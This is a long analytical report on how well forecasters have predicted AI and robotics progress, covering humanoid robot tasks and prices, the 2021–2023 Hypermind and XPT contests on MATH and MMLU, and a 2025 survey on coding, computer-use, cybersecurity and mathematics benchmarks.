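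In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that humanoid robot developers collect the wrong data and try to learn the wrong thing. They train hands largely from visual observation, but a video of someone picking up an egg shows only where the fingers go, not how hard they press or how the grip changes when the shell starts to slip. He connects this to a distinction he drew in 1991 between situated robots, which respond to the world around them, and embodied robots, which also feel the immediate physical results of their own actions. A talking robot face that reacts to a visitor is situated but hardly embodied. He thinks current training leaves robots as "just apps with legs and arms" because it ignores forces and inertia or tries to cancel them out.

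Suction grippers support his case. Once a robot has chosen where to grip and which cup to use, the suction and flexible plastic complete the grip, so pictures alone may be enough to train it. He also sees the most progress since 2018 in suction. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company Haptica Robotics works on a sense of touch for robots, told Fortune (2025) that humanoids have "a very, very big hill to climb". Both she and the people who consider the problem small have a commercial interest in their views.

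Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key, which a roboticist who had set the task as a challenge called extremely hard without force sensing. This is some evidence against Brooks's argument about touch. But Rivière and Denain point out that the robot aligned the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those particular locks. The disagreement would narrow if a robot without touch sensors could handle a drawer of unfamiliar small objects at close to human speed. Brooks also suggests that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but he is less sure of this and says it may not hold up.

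His second objection is to legs. He estimates that the danger of a falling or flailing humanoid grows roughly with the cube of its weight, so halving the weight would cut the danger to about an eighth. But a light robot can't carry much or hold up an elderly person who stumbles, and care in the home is one of the main arguments for giving robots a human shape.

### What the optimists forecast

Prices fell about as fast as the optimists hoped. *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), a promotional report from that December, put the cost of a humanoid at $250,000 and quoted Musk's prediction of $20,000. Fourteen months later, Rivière and Denain listed Neo at $20,000 and Unitree's G1 at $13,500, though Figure's robot cost $130,000. The comparison is inexact because it mixes production costs with selling prices and covers different machines. Still, a late-2024 forecast that a humanoid would sell for $20,000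 within about a year would have been right.

Forecasts of useful work did worse. In July 2024 Musk, who also heads Tesla, wrote on X that the company would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. In February 2026 the evidence that Tesla's Optimus could do one household chore came from a demonstration in a training warehouse. Rivière and Denain report that it picked up a rubbish bag, opened an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, with no sign that it could do this anywhere else. A review of public demonstrations can't rule out unannounced work inside Tesla's factories, but it doesn't support the 2025 forecast. On sales to other companies, *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026), by New Market Pitch, which sells market research, lists Agility Robotics' Digit as the commercial leader in April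 2026 and Unitree and AgiBot as the leaders in shipments.

1X's forecast of deliveries to American homes in 2026 is much easier to meet. A single delivered robot would be enough, even if a remote operator moved its arms. Brooks cites a much bolder forecast from the head of a humanoid company, who expects humanoid robots in 10% of US households by 2030. With some 130 million households, that means 13 million robots. Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million to be sold for domestic tasks worldwide before 2031, about a quarter as many. Only 23 people had entered a forecast, so that number is weak evidence.

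Many people in the industry are more cautious. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which Kaan Dogrusoz, head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that failed because the technology wasn't ready. Trade bodies avoid being wrong by making vague forecasts. According to The Robot Report, the International Federation of Robotics once predicted "progress in humanoid robots" for the year ahead, which almost any new prototype would satisfy.

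Marcus predicted that 2025 would bring a lot of hype about humanoids but nothing remotely close to Rosie, the robot housekeeper from *The Jetsons*. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen by early 2026, so he was right on any sensible reading, though "remotely close" doesn't specify what a robot would have had to do. A more exact sceptical forecast failed. The State of AI Report had predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* puts investment at about $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, and marks the prediction as a miss. The report's doubts about deployment may still prove right, but its forecast wrongly assumed that investors would wait for robots to be useful.

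Metaculus forecasters put the probability that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will be priced under $20,000 before 2030 at 74% in July 2026, up from 45% in October 2025. The G1 already costs less than that, and Neo would meet the price limit if it cost a dollar less, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether such a cheap robot will be general-purpose and able to learn. An expert panel surveyed in 2020 and 2021 was asked what share of the time spent on a chore machines could automate. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* reports that the panel answered 47% for washing dishes within ten years, but it is hard to say what a robot would have to do for that answer to be correct.

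Robotics needs its own forecasts, separate from those for general AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines general AI to cover only jobs that are mainly non-physical, so AI could meet that definition in a year when no robot can load a dishwasher. The institute's monthly panel of AI experts and strong forecasters has devoted one recent round to robotics.

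### Fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain made robot abilities easier to forecast by writing out what each task involves. For every task they looked at the success rate, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer, which means coping with new objects and places. They judged whichever robot did best, humanoid or not, and excluded machines that follow a script or a remote operator. Then they put each task into one of five categories:

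- early research: only fragments of the task shown;
- significant limits in lab: individual skills shown, under severe constraints;
- validated in lab: most of the required abilities shown in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability;
- pilot: real use, limited in area or scope;
- production: commercial use with proven economic value.

| Task | Category | Evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect or survey underwater | Production | Commercial vehicles, one reaching depths of 300 metres |
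| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Paying customers, in small zones |
| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot | Airport wheelchairs, perhaps on fixed routes |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
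| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% accuracy for an hour, four times slower than a worker |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Keys, earphones and laces, but no transfer to new ones |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Shown only on ports that are easy to reach |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does all three parts of the job |
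| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, and water poured on leaves |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot has closed the bag |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | People still peel and cut the ingredients |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A person drives the screws |

Navigation did best because small errors matter less. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Simulations of movement also transfer to reality better because there are no contact forces to model. Warehouse picking succeeds because the owner can arrange the building around the robot. In a home, people buy new pans, move the furniture and leave food to dry on the plates, and robots have seldom shown that they can handle such changes.

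Most robots were three to ten times slower than people, but this matters less because they can work longer. In a 20-hour day, a package sorter at a quarter of human speed would do five hours' worth of human work, which is less than one shift, while a machine at 60% of human speed would do 12 hours' worth. In a home, the owner can leave the robot to work unattended.

A task's category depends heavily on how it is defined. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and customers accepted 99% of them. In a separate 24-hour run, one machine folded over 850 napkins without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate. If the task had been "fold towels", it would have earned at least a pilot rating, but it was "fold basic laundry", which includes trousers, sweaters and sheets, so it stayed in the laboratory category.

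One of the two production ratings also looks too high. The picking task requires handling items that vary widely in both weight and fragility. Amazon's Vulcan arm can handle a bag of sweets, but it was officially still in a test phase a year earlier. Boston Dynamics' Stretch is fully commercial, but it unloads cardboard boxes. Together they cover the task, though neither clearly does all of it. Someone betting on a move from one category to the next would want to know whether two specialised machines can jointly qualify for a rating.

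### Pretrained robots against specialists

Most manipulation results in the review come from robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Some start from models of images and text, others from video, large simulations or recordings of real robots. In the last decade, adapting a pretrained language model began to work better than training a new one for every task. Rivière and Denain see early evidence that the same shift has happened in manipulation.

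Their best experimental evidence comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, with specialist models that had each learned only one task. The robots made 1,800 attempts in the real world and 47,000 in simulation, and the pretrained model matched or outperformed the specialists on nearly all tasks. The result supports pretraining as the better default, but it doesn't show a large gain on every task, and 96% of the attempts were in simulation.

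The paper gives more weight to the fact that every leading company working on the hardest tasks has chosen a pretrained model. These choices are not a reliable measure of how well such models work, since companies also copy one another and follow what investors like. Robots already do simpler tasks commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, where purpose-built systems work well. Pretrained models still need task-specific data to do their best on difficult jobs. Physical Intelligence collected up to about nine hours of it for most of its challenge tasks.

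### Why there is no trend line to extend

Forecasters can take a household benchmark from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which found that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). The odds of success are therefore 0.12/0.88, or 0.14. The success rate would rise to 21% if those odds doubled in a year and to 35% if they quadrupled, but one score isn't enough to judge which is more likely.

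Long chores also hide progress, as ARC-AGI-3 did. Suppose a chore has ten steps and the robot must get every one right. At 81% success per step, it finishes the chore 12% of the time, at 95% it finishes 60% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 90% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again would finish more often.

Repeated testing is expensive because someone has to own the robot and reset the room after each attempt. If two robots each succeed about half the time, each needs about 200 attempts before a gap of ten percentage points between them equals two standard errors. At ten minutes per attempt, those 400 attempts take about 67 hours, for one comparison on one task. A language model can answer several hundred questions in a small fraction of that time.

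*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments as a way to get by with fewer tests. On RoboArena, a community-run service, evaluators compare two control programs at a time, and the results produce an Elo rating like a chess player's. In the usual formula, program A beats program B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R is a program's rating, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. This works well for deciding who is ahead. It is a poor baseline for a year-ahead forecast, because the ratings are relative: if every program improved by the same amount, the gaps between them would stay as they were. Teams can also game it. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some volunteered to assess pairs of programs and then often didn't complete the evaluations assigned to them.

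Hidden human help is a harder problem because it can change what a success means, and a count of driverless rides does not measure it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a person to confirm, and that these requests had piled up. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Brooks cites the episode as evidence of how much the service relies on people, including gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open.

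Food delivery shows the same difficulty. Rivière and Denain rate it as a pilot deployment because robots make real deliveries to paying customers. Brooks says every delivery involves at least three people: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands by to take over. Both accounts could describe the same robots. A resolution criterion could settle the matter by counting remote interventions per 100 deliveries, if the companies published them.

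Hardware also slows the spread of robots. A developer can copy a new language model to thousands of computers in a day, but a company that wants thousands more robots needs factories, motors and batteries. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates plausible production rates from earlier products, the time needed to build factories, and the supply of components. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which forecasts employment in manual jobs, Rivière points out that replacing seven million jobs takes a lot of robots. These limits make one-year sales easier to forecast, because companies can ship only what existing factories can produce by next December. Over longer periods, Brooks warns against expecting a quick transformation, because the technologies that reshaped the economy each took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

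### Is robot learning speeding up?

Speakers at the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting argued that the main technical obstacles in robotics had been overcome. The Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) reports that they also said home robots need further advances. This qualification is important because the largest forecasts place the robots in homes.

Physical Intelligence's test results are better evidence than speeches. Its laundry model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it hadn't seen before, and its tidying model, trained on data from about 104 homes, performed nearly as well as a version trained directly in the test homes. Both results concern transfer, which Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck. If broad training keeps improving transfer, a company won't have to start over for each new chore, and robots could improve at several tasks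 in the same year.

Progress in language models may help too. Anthropic tested its models as supervisors of a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Newer language models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. The robot program still did worse with a supervisor than alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap. So far, the strongest supervisors have improved results only on tasks that the program couldn't do by itself. If this trend continues, robots will benefit from each new language model without waiting for new hardware.

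A shortage of data could slow progress. Text for language models was already on the internet, but someone has to collect most recordings of robots at work. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the speed of future advances depends on high-quality training data and on how well developers combine it with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes promising video models that are beginning to learn how physical objects behave, but calls the move into physical spaces "still early". More video would do little to address Brooks's complaint that pictures leave out forces.

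The claim of acceleration would be easy to test if Epoch AI repeated its ratings. Ten of the 14 tasks were below the pilot stage in February 2026. A forecaster could predict that at least two of them will move up a category by February 2027, under the same task descriptions. If each task had a 20% chance of moving up, the probability would be 62% if the tasks moved independently (1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹), but 20% if one advance in pretraining lifted either all ten or none.

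## Contests on mathematics and exam benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

The belief that forecasters underestimate AI comes in large part from a contest that began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned members of the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. These forecasts had a named test, a known starting score and a fixed date, unlike most forecasts about robots.

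Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests and requires the model to write its own answers. Computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects at levels from high school to professional. The other two benchmarks tested vision. Something-Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what happens in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures whether it can still classify pictures altered to fool it.

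Between 60 and 70 people took part, and each gave a probability distribution for every score. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, split across the four dates, with more money for the later ones. This averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per question. Professional forecasters of this kind are usually paid under a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards them for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

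### The results for June 2022

The errors differed greatly by skill. The table gives them in percentage points and in log-odds, which allow for the different starting levels.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score | Error in points | Error in log-odds | Forecasters' 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | Result far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | Result above it |
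| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | Result inside, towards the top |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | Result inside, towards the bottom |

A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% in 2022 extremely unlikely. The record that year was already close to their median forecast for June 2025, which was 52%.

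If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more falling outside would have been about 5%. But MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, so their two misses count as roughly one and a half independent misses. The MMLU forecast was also off by only 0.44 in log-odds, slightly less than the typical error of 0.5 assumed in the earlier invented example, so its main fault was that the interval was too narrow.

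Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which capped how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his entries, later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result if there had been no cap. But he thought the MATH result, 50.3%, would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap.

Low pay doesn't explain the MATH error either. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026. Its members could draw any distribution they liked, but 50.3% was still at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for a date four years later.

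Steinhardt had been even more cautious. In 2021 he wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his range for 2025 would have included 50% on MATH. He suspected that most researchers would have done worse, but none had recorded a forecast. His evidence was his impression of colleagues and a remark from someone who had called the benchmark pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

He found the shortfall on adversarial CIFAR-10 worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. The shortfall is weak evidence for such a broad claim because it comes from one image benchmark, the forecast was less than four points too high, and the result fell within the forecast interval.

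### Minerva

The record on MATH went from 6.9% to 50.3% in a single step, with Google's language model Minerva. Four things contributed to the gain:

- Scale. The largest version had 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and scored about seven points higher than the version with 62 billion.
- Technical text. Google gave the model further training on about 26 billion tokens, or word fragments, from scientific papers and web pages containing formulas.
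- Step-by-step answers. The model wrote out its working before the final answer, so it never had to get from the problem to the solution in one leap.
- Majority voting. The model solved each problem many times, and the most common final answer counted.

Voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts, can raise a score by many points without any change to the model. Suppose 35% of attempts at a problem reach the right answer and 10% reach the most common wrong one. In 64 attempts, the right answer will get about 22 votes and that wrong answer about six, so the vote will nearly always be correct. Voting makes results worse on problems where a wrong answer is the most common. It therefore helps most when a model gets problems right often but not reliably, and a model that scores 7% with single attempts may be closer to a high score than it appears.

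Extrapolating a trend could hardly have predicted the rise in MATH scores. In mid-2021 there were only a few results on the benchmark, all of them low, and none used majority voting. The only visible trend was across model sizes, and it was nearly flat. The benchmark's creators, quoted in Planned Obsolescence, concluded that "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale" would be needed if that trend continued. They were right, and the improvements arrived within about a year and a half. Hypermind's median forecast was fairly bold, implying that the odds of a correct answer would double in a year, but the odds rose nearly 14-fold.

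Other benchmarks would have been a better guide to progress on MATH. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the original paper. A 2021 review plotted results on many datasets over time and found the same pattern of very large early gains followed by slower ones. A forecaster who knew these cases could have kept a low median for MATH and still given a score above 50% a chance of several per cent. The size of that chance is hard to estimate because people remember benchmarks that were solved quickly better than those that stayed hard.

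Google published Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the resolution date for the forecasts. If it had appeared a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasters would then have seemed to expect too much of AI in mathematics, at least until the following summer, when the best score was more than three times the 21% they had predicted for 2023.

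### The second round

In July 2022, after an hour-long exercise with his research group, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He used three approaches to forecast performance on MATH.

He first listed possible improvements to Minerva. Better ways of combining many answers might add 8 points, and at most 25. Fine-tuning on more data might add about 5, and better step-by-step prompting 3 to 5. He didn't expect all of these to happen, but he found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine and 21 fairly plausible.

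He then looked at the record's pace of improvement, about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85% in another year. Because early gains on a benchmark are usually the largest, he cut the pace to 60% of that rate, which gave an estimate of 71%.

His last method was to count publications. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year, and the Poisson formula gives an 18% chance of none in the next year. For papers about mathematics, he assumed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress, higher than the 6% he would get by multiplying the two, because a year with no new record-setting model is probably also more likely to have no mathematics papers, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

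For MMLU he started with a gap between two existing models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Using Minerva's scores on those subjects would add

(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

so a system that combined the strengths of both would score 74.2% without any new idea. Adding three quarters of the usual yearly gain brought him to 85%, and he leaned towards a median of 83% before lowering it somewhat for the chance that no better model would appear.

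| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's median at that time, for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Best score by 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Where the result fell in Steinhardt's distribution | 41st percentile | 66th percentile |

The 41st percentile means that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so both results were close to the middle of his range. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the other forecasters. The Metaculus crowd was slightly more optimistic than he was on both benchmarks, with a median of 74% on MATH, and did slightly better overall. Its forecasts come from Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and a matching MMLU question, which used Hypermind's dates.

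Hypermind did well on MATH, where its fairly narrow range contained the result. The MMLU result fell far outside its distribution for the second year running. Its July median for MMLU was below the 74.2% that Steinhardt calculated from two models that already existed, and its members could update their forecasts until mid-August, a month after he published his reasoning. A participant commenting on the results suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had anchored less informed forecasters to low numbers, and wondered whether some had never updated their 2021 entries.

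The same participant had declined to forecast MMLU because he already knew GPT-4's score, months before the public did. Some of the apparently poor forecasting was therefore due to forecasters lacking information that people inside or close to the leading companies already had. Outsiders face this problem whenever a developer has finished a model but not yet announced it.

Steinhardt also checked whether the gain on MATH had come from the sources he had predicted. OpenAI researchers had set the record by fine-tuning GPT-4 to write its solutions in separate steps. He guessed that GPT-4's better balance of size and data had added 4 points, its greater size 5, still more training data 2, and training on step-by-step solutions 8, while a smaller amount of specialised mathematics text had subtracted 1. These estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3, and are rough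 because OpenAI had published little about how it trained the model. Most of the sources were on his list from the year before, but he had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data too, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

The rules affected the outcome again. The same OpenAI paper described a better method of choosing among many answers, which raised the score by about ten more points but used training data that the contest didn't allow. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that runs code. One of MATH's creators objected that code lets a model find many answers by trying a thousand possibilities, and that the human scores came from people without calculators. The wording of the Metaculus question didn't seem to exclude such tools.

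### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger group of forecasters had considered the same benchmarks in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the institute's tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October that year. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and they were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The tournament mainly covered catastrophic risk over decades, with shorter-term questions to test participants' accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion left both groups' views of long-run threats almost unchanged.

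The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts a great deal between the first and final stages of XPT. At first they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, because many hadn't taken Minerva into account. One participant cited the results of Steinhardt's first contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, so XPT was not a fully independent test of forecasters' instincts.

XPT had no question about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus forecasts from August 2023, which had the benefit of an extra year of information. A forecaster's 95th percentile should be exceeded one time in 20. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that scores on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that scores on MMLU would. For the AI experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. Steinhardt concluded that the experts had sensible medians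 but were overconfident about the extremes, while the superforecasters expected too little progress overall. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by XPT's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. His ranking included his own forecasts and relied on two questions that were both settled by GPT-4, but independent evidence later supported placing the experts above the superforecasters.

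That support came in September 2025, when the institute evaluated the 38 of XPT's 172 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The last row refers to AI systems' gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

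| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. No single expert forecast was badly wrong. If 21.4% is the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the real one, the result was at about the 79th percentile of their forecast, and a good forecaster will see about one result in five land higher than that. Four results on the high side are stronger evidence that the experts underestimated progress, although the four aren't independent because they all reflect the same progress in language models.

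Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The climate questions help explain why the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts overall despite doing worse on AI. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32, but the result was 0.01. In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI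 but less accurate about climate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because some questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither was true of MATH, where a forecast of no change from Minerva's score would have been badly wrong, so the result is a poor guide to benchmarks with fast-rising scores.

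### Whether the bias is general

These contests may not show that forecasters generally underestimate AI, or that year-ahead forecasts should be shifted upwards, because the evidence comes from a handful of related benchmarks that researchers had built to be difficult. On such a test, a result can land much further above the forecast than below it. A record can't fall, so the lowest possible result on MATH in June 2022 was 6.9%, less than six points below the median forecast, while the highest was 87 points above it. The average error can therefore look like strong evidence of pessimism even if forecasters are too low only half the time.

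In a 2022 discussion, one forecaster questioned whether forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. The forecaster cited an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, which had found "weak evidence to suggest the community expected more AI progress than actually occurred" but described this as inconclusive. The forecaster granted that MATH and MMLU were more relevant to general progress than the average Metaculus question, but didn't think that two benchmarks strongly outweighed the earlier finding.

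The point about room for surprise applies to the size of the errors, but probability distributions already allow for it. However lopsided the possibilities were, a calibrated forecaster would have expected one result in 20 to land above the 95th percentile. Hypermind's members missed on MMLU two years in a row, although scores on that benchmark were in the middle of its range. Steinhardt and the organisers of XPT both fixed their questions in advance, so nobody chose the benchmarks after seeing the results. The superforecasters' low probabilities for four AI results make it likely that generalists expected too little from language models in those years.

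The evidence doesn't extend to AI as a whole. Planned Obsolescence, which argues that most experts were surprised, also reports surveys by the research group AI Impacts with errors in both directions. Experts who answered in 2016 were fairly well calibrated overall, but language and programming advanced faster than they expected, and robotics and game-playing more slowly. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, another group thought a model that could write a high-school history essay was years away. This fits the first Hypermind contest, in which the two large misses were on language benchmarks and the forecast for robustness was too optimistic.

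Even on mathematics, forecasters corrected much of their error after seeing Minerva's large jump. In July 2022 the Metaculus median for MATH in June 2025 was 88%, compared with Hypermind's 52% a year earlier. A similar Metaculus question, Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Measured against that result, the July 2022 forecast was about seven points too low, while Hypermind's was more than 40 points too low. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts came close to the results on several benchmarks, so always adding a large correction because of Minerva would have made those forecasts too high.

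## Surveys on coding, computer use and mathematics, 2025 and 2026

The 2025 forecasts came from a survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025, as well as OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering the data. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024, so only the later respondents knew about its large jump in scores.

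AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their results can't show how accurately people who expect slower progress, or AI researchers as a whole, would have forecast.

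### The five benchmarks

The baselines in the table are those respondents saw after o3's announcement. A positive error means the outcome was higher than the median forecast.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Not a percentage |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
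| Cybench | Tasks from cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

On the four percentage benchmarks, the median forecast had a root-mean-square error of 0.65 in log-odds. A forecast of no change from the baselines would have had an error of 1.57, so the median forecast was much more accurate. Individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had failed to beat a no-change forecast.

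The median FrontierMath forecast was close to the result because it combined two groups with large errors in opposite directions. In early December, before o3, the best score was 2% and the median forecast was about 30 points too low, an underestimate like the one in the contest that missed Minerva. By January, after OpenAI had reported about 24% for o3, the median was about 10 points too high. The test conditions also changed. OpenAI reported the 24%, while Epoch AI measured the eventual 40.7% and scored o3 at no more than 18.7%.

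Late respondents also had an advantage on the leaderboard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Daniel Kokotajlo, who works there, 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who forecast before o3 was announced. The 40 people ahead of him therefore included seven early respondents (5% of that group) and 33 late ones (12%). People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as people who expected them later.

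A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Those with RE-Bench forecasts near the middle mostly extended the past rate of improvement, but they arrived at different numbers, apparently because they used different data. A few predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums for the seven tasks, and Epoch AI suspects that they had not looked at the maximums. RE-Bench gives 0 to the starting code and 1 to an expert's reference solution. A typical human expert reaches 0.66 in eight hours and one at the 90th percentile reaches 1.22, so the outcome of 1.13 is a high score. It is also uncertain, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were not tested, and either might have done better.

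On Cybench, many respondents stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that does well on the benchmark might also help real attackers, but companies did publish them.

The survey also gave respondents an outdated baseline of 35% for Cybench. US government testers had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't know this while the survey was running. The median forecast of 62% implied that the odds of success would roughly triple from the listed baseline. Tripling the odds from the 45% baseline gives a success rate of 71%, so the wrong baseline could account for about nine of the 20 points by which the forecast fell short.

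Respondents used similar kinds of evidence for SWE-bench Verified, and their forecast was too high. Some thought reasoning models suited coding tasks. Others pointed to incentives, since developers train hard for this benchmark and Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model. Others argued that benchmark scores follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. With the record apparently at 72%, they thought scores were on the steep part and would soon be close to 90%.

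Under the survey's rules, the best score in December 2024 was 62%, not 72%. Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts, and they accepted only single attempts because a working engineer can't check a solution against the benchmark's hidden tests. The median forecast implied that the odds would grow 2.9-fold, and the same growth from 62% gives 82.5%, close to the actual 80.9%. Respondents may not have reasoned this way, and some early ones started from 55%, the first baseline they saw. But on both coding and security, the forecast growth was more accurate than the forecast score.

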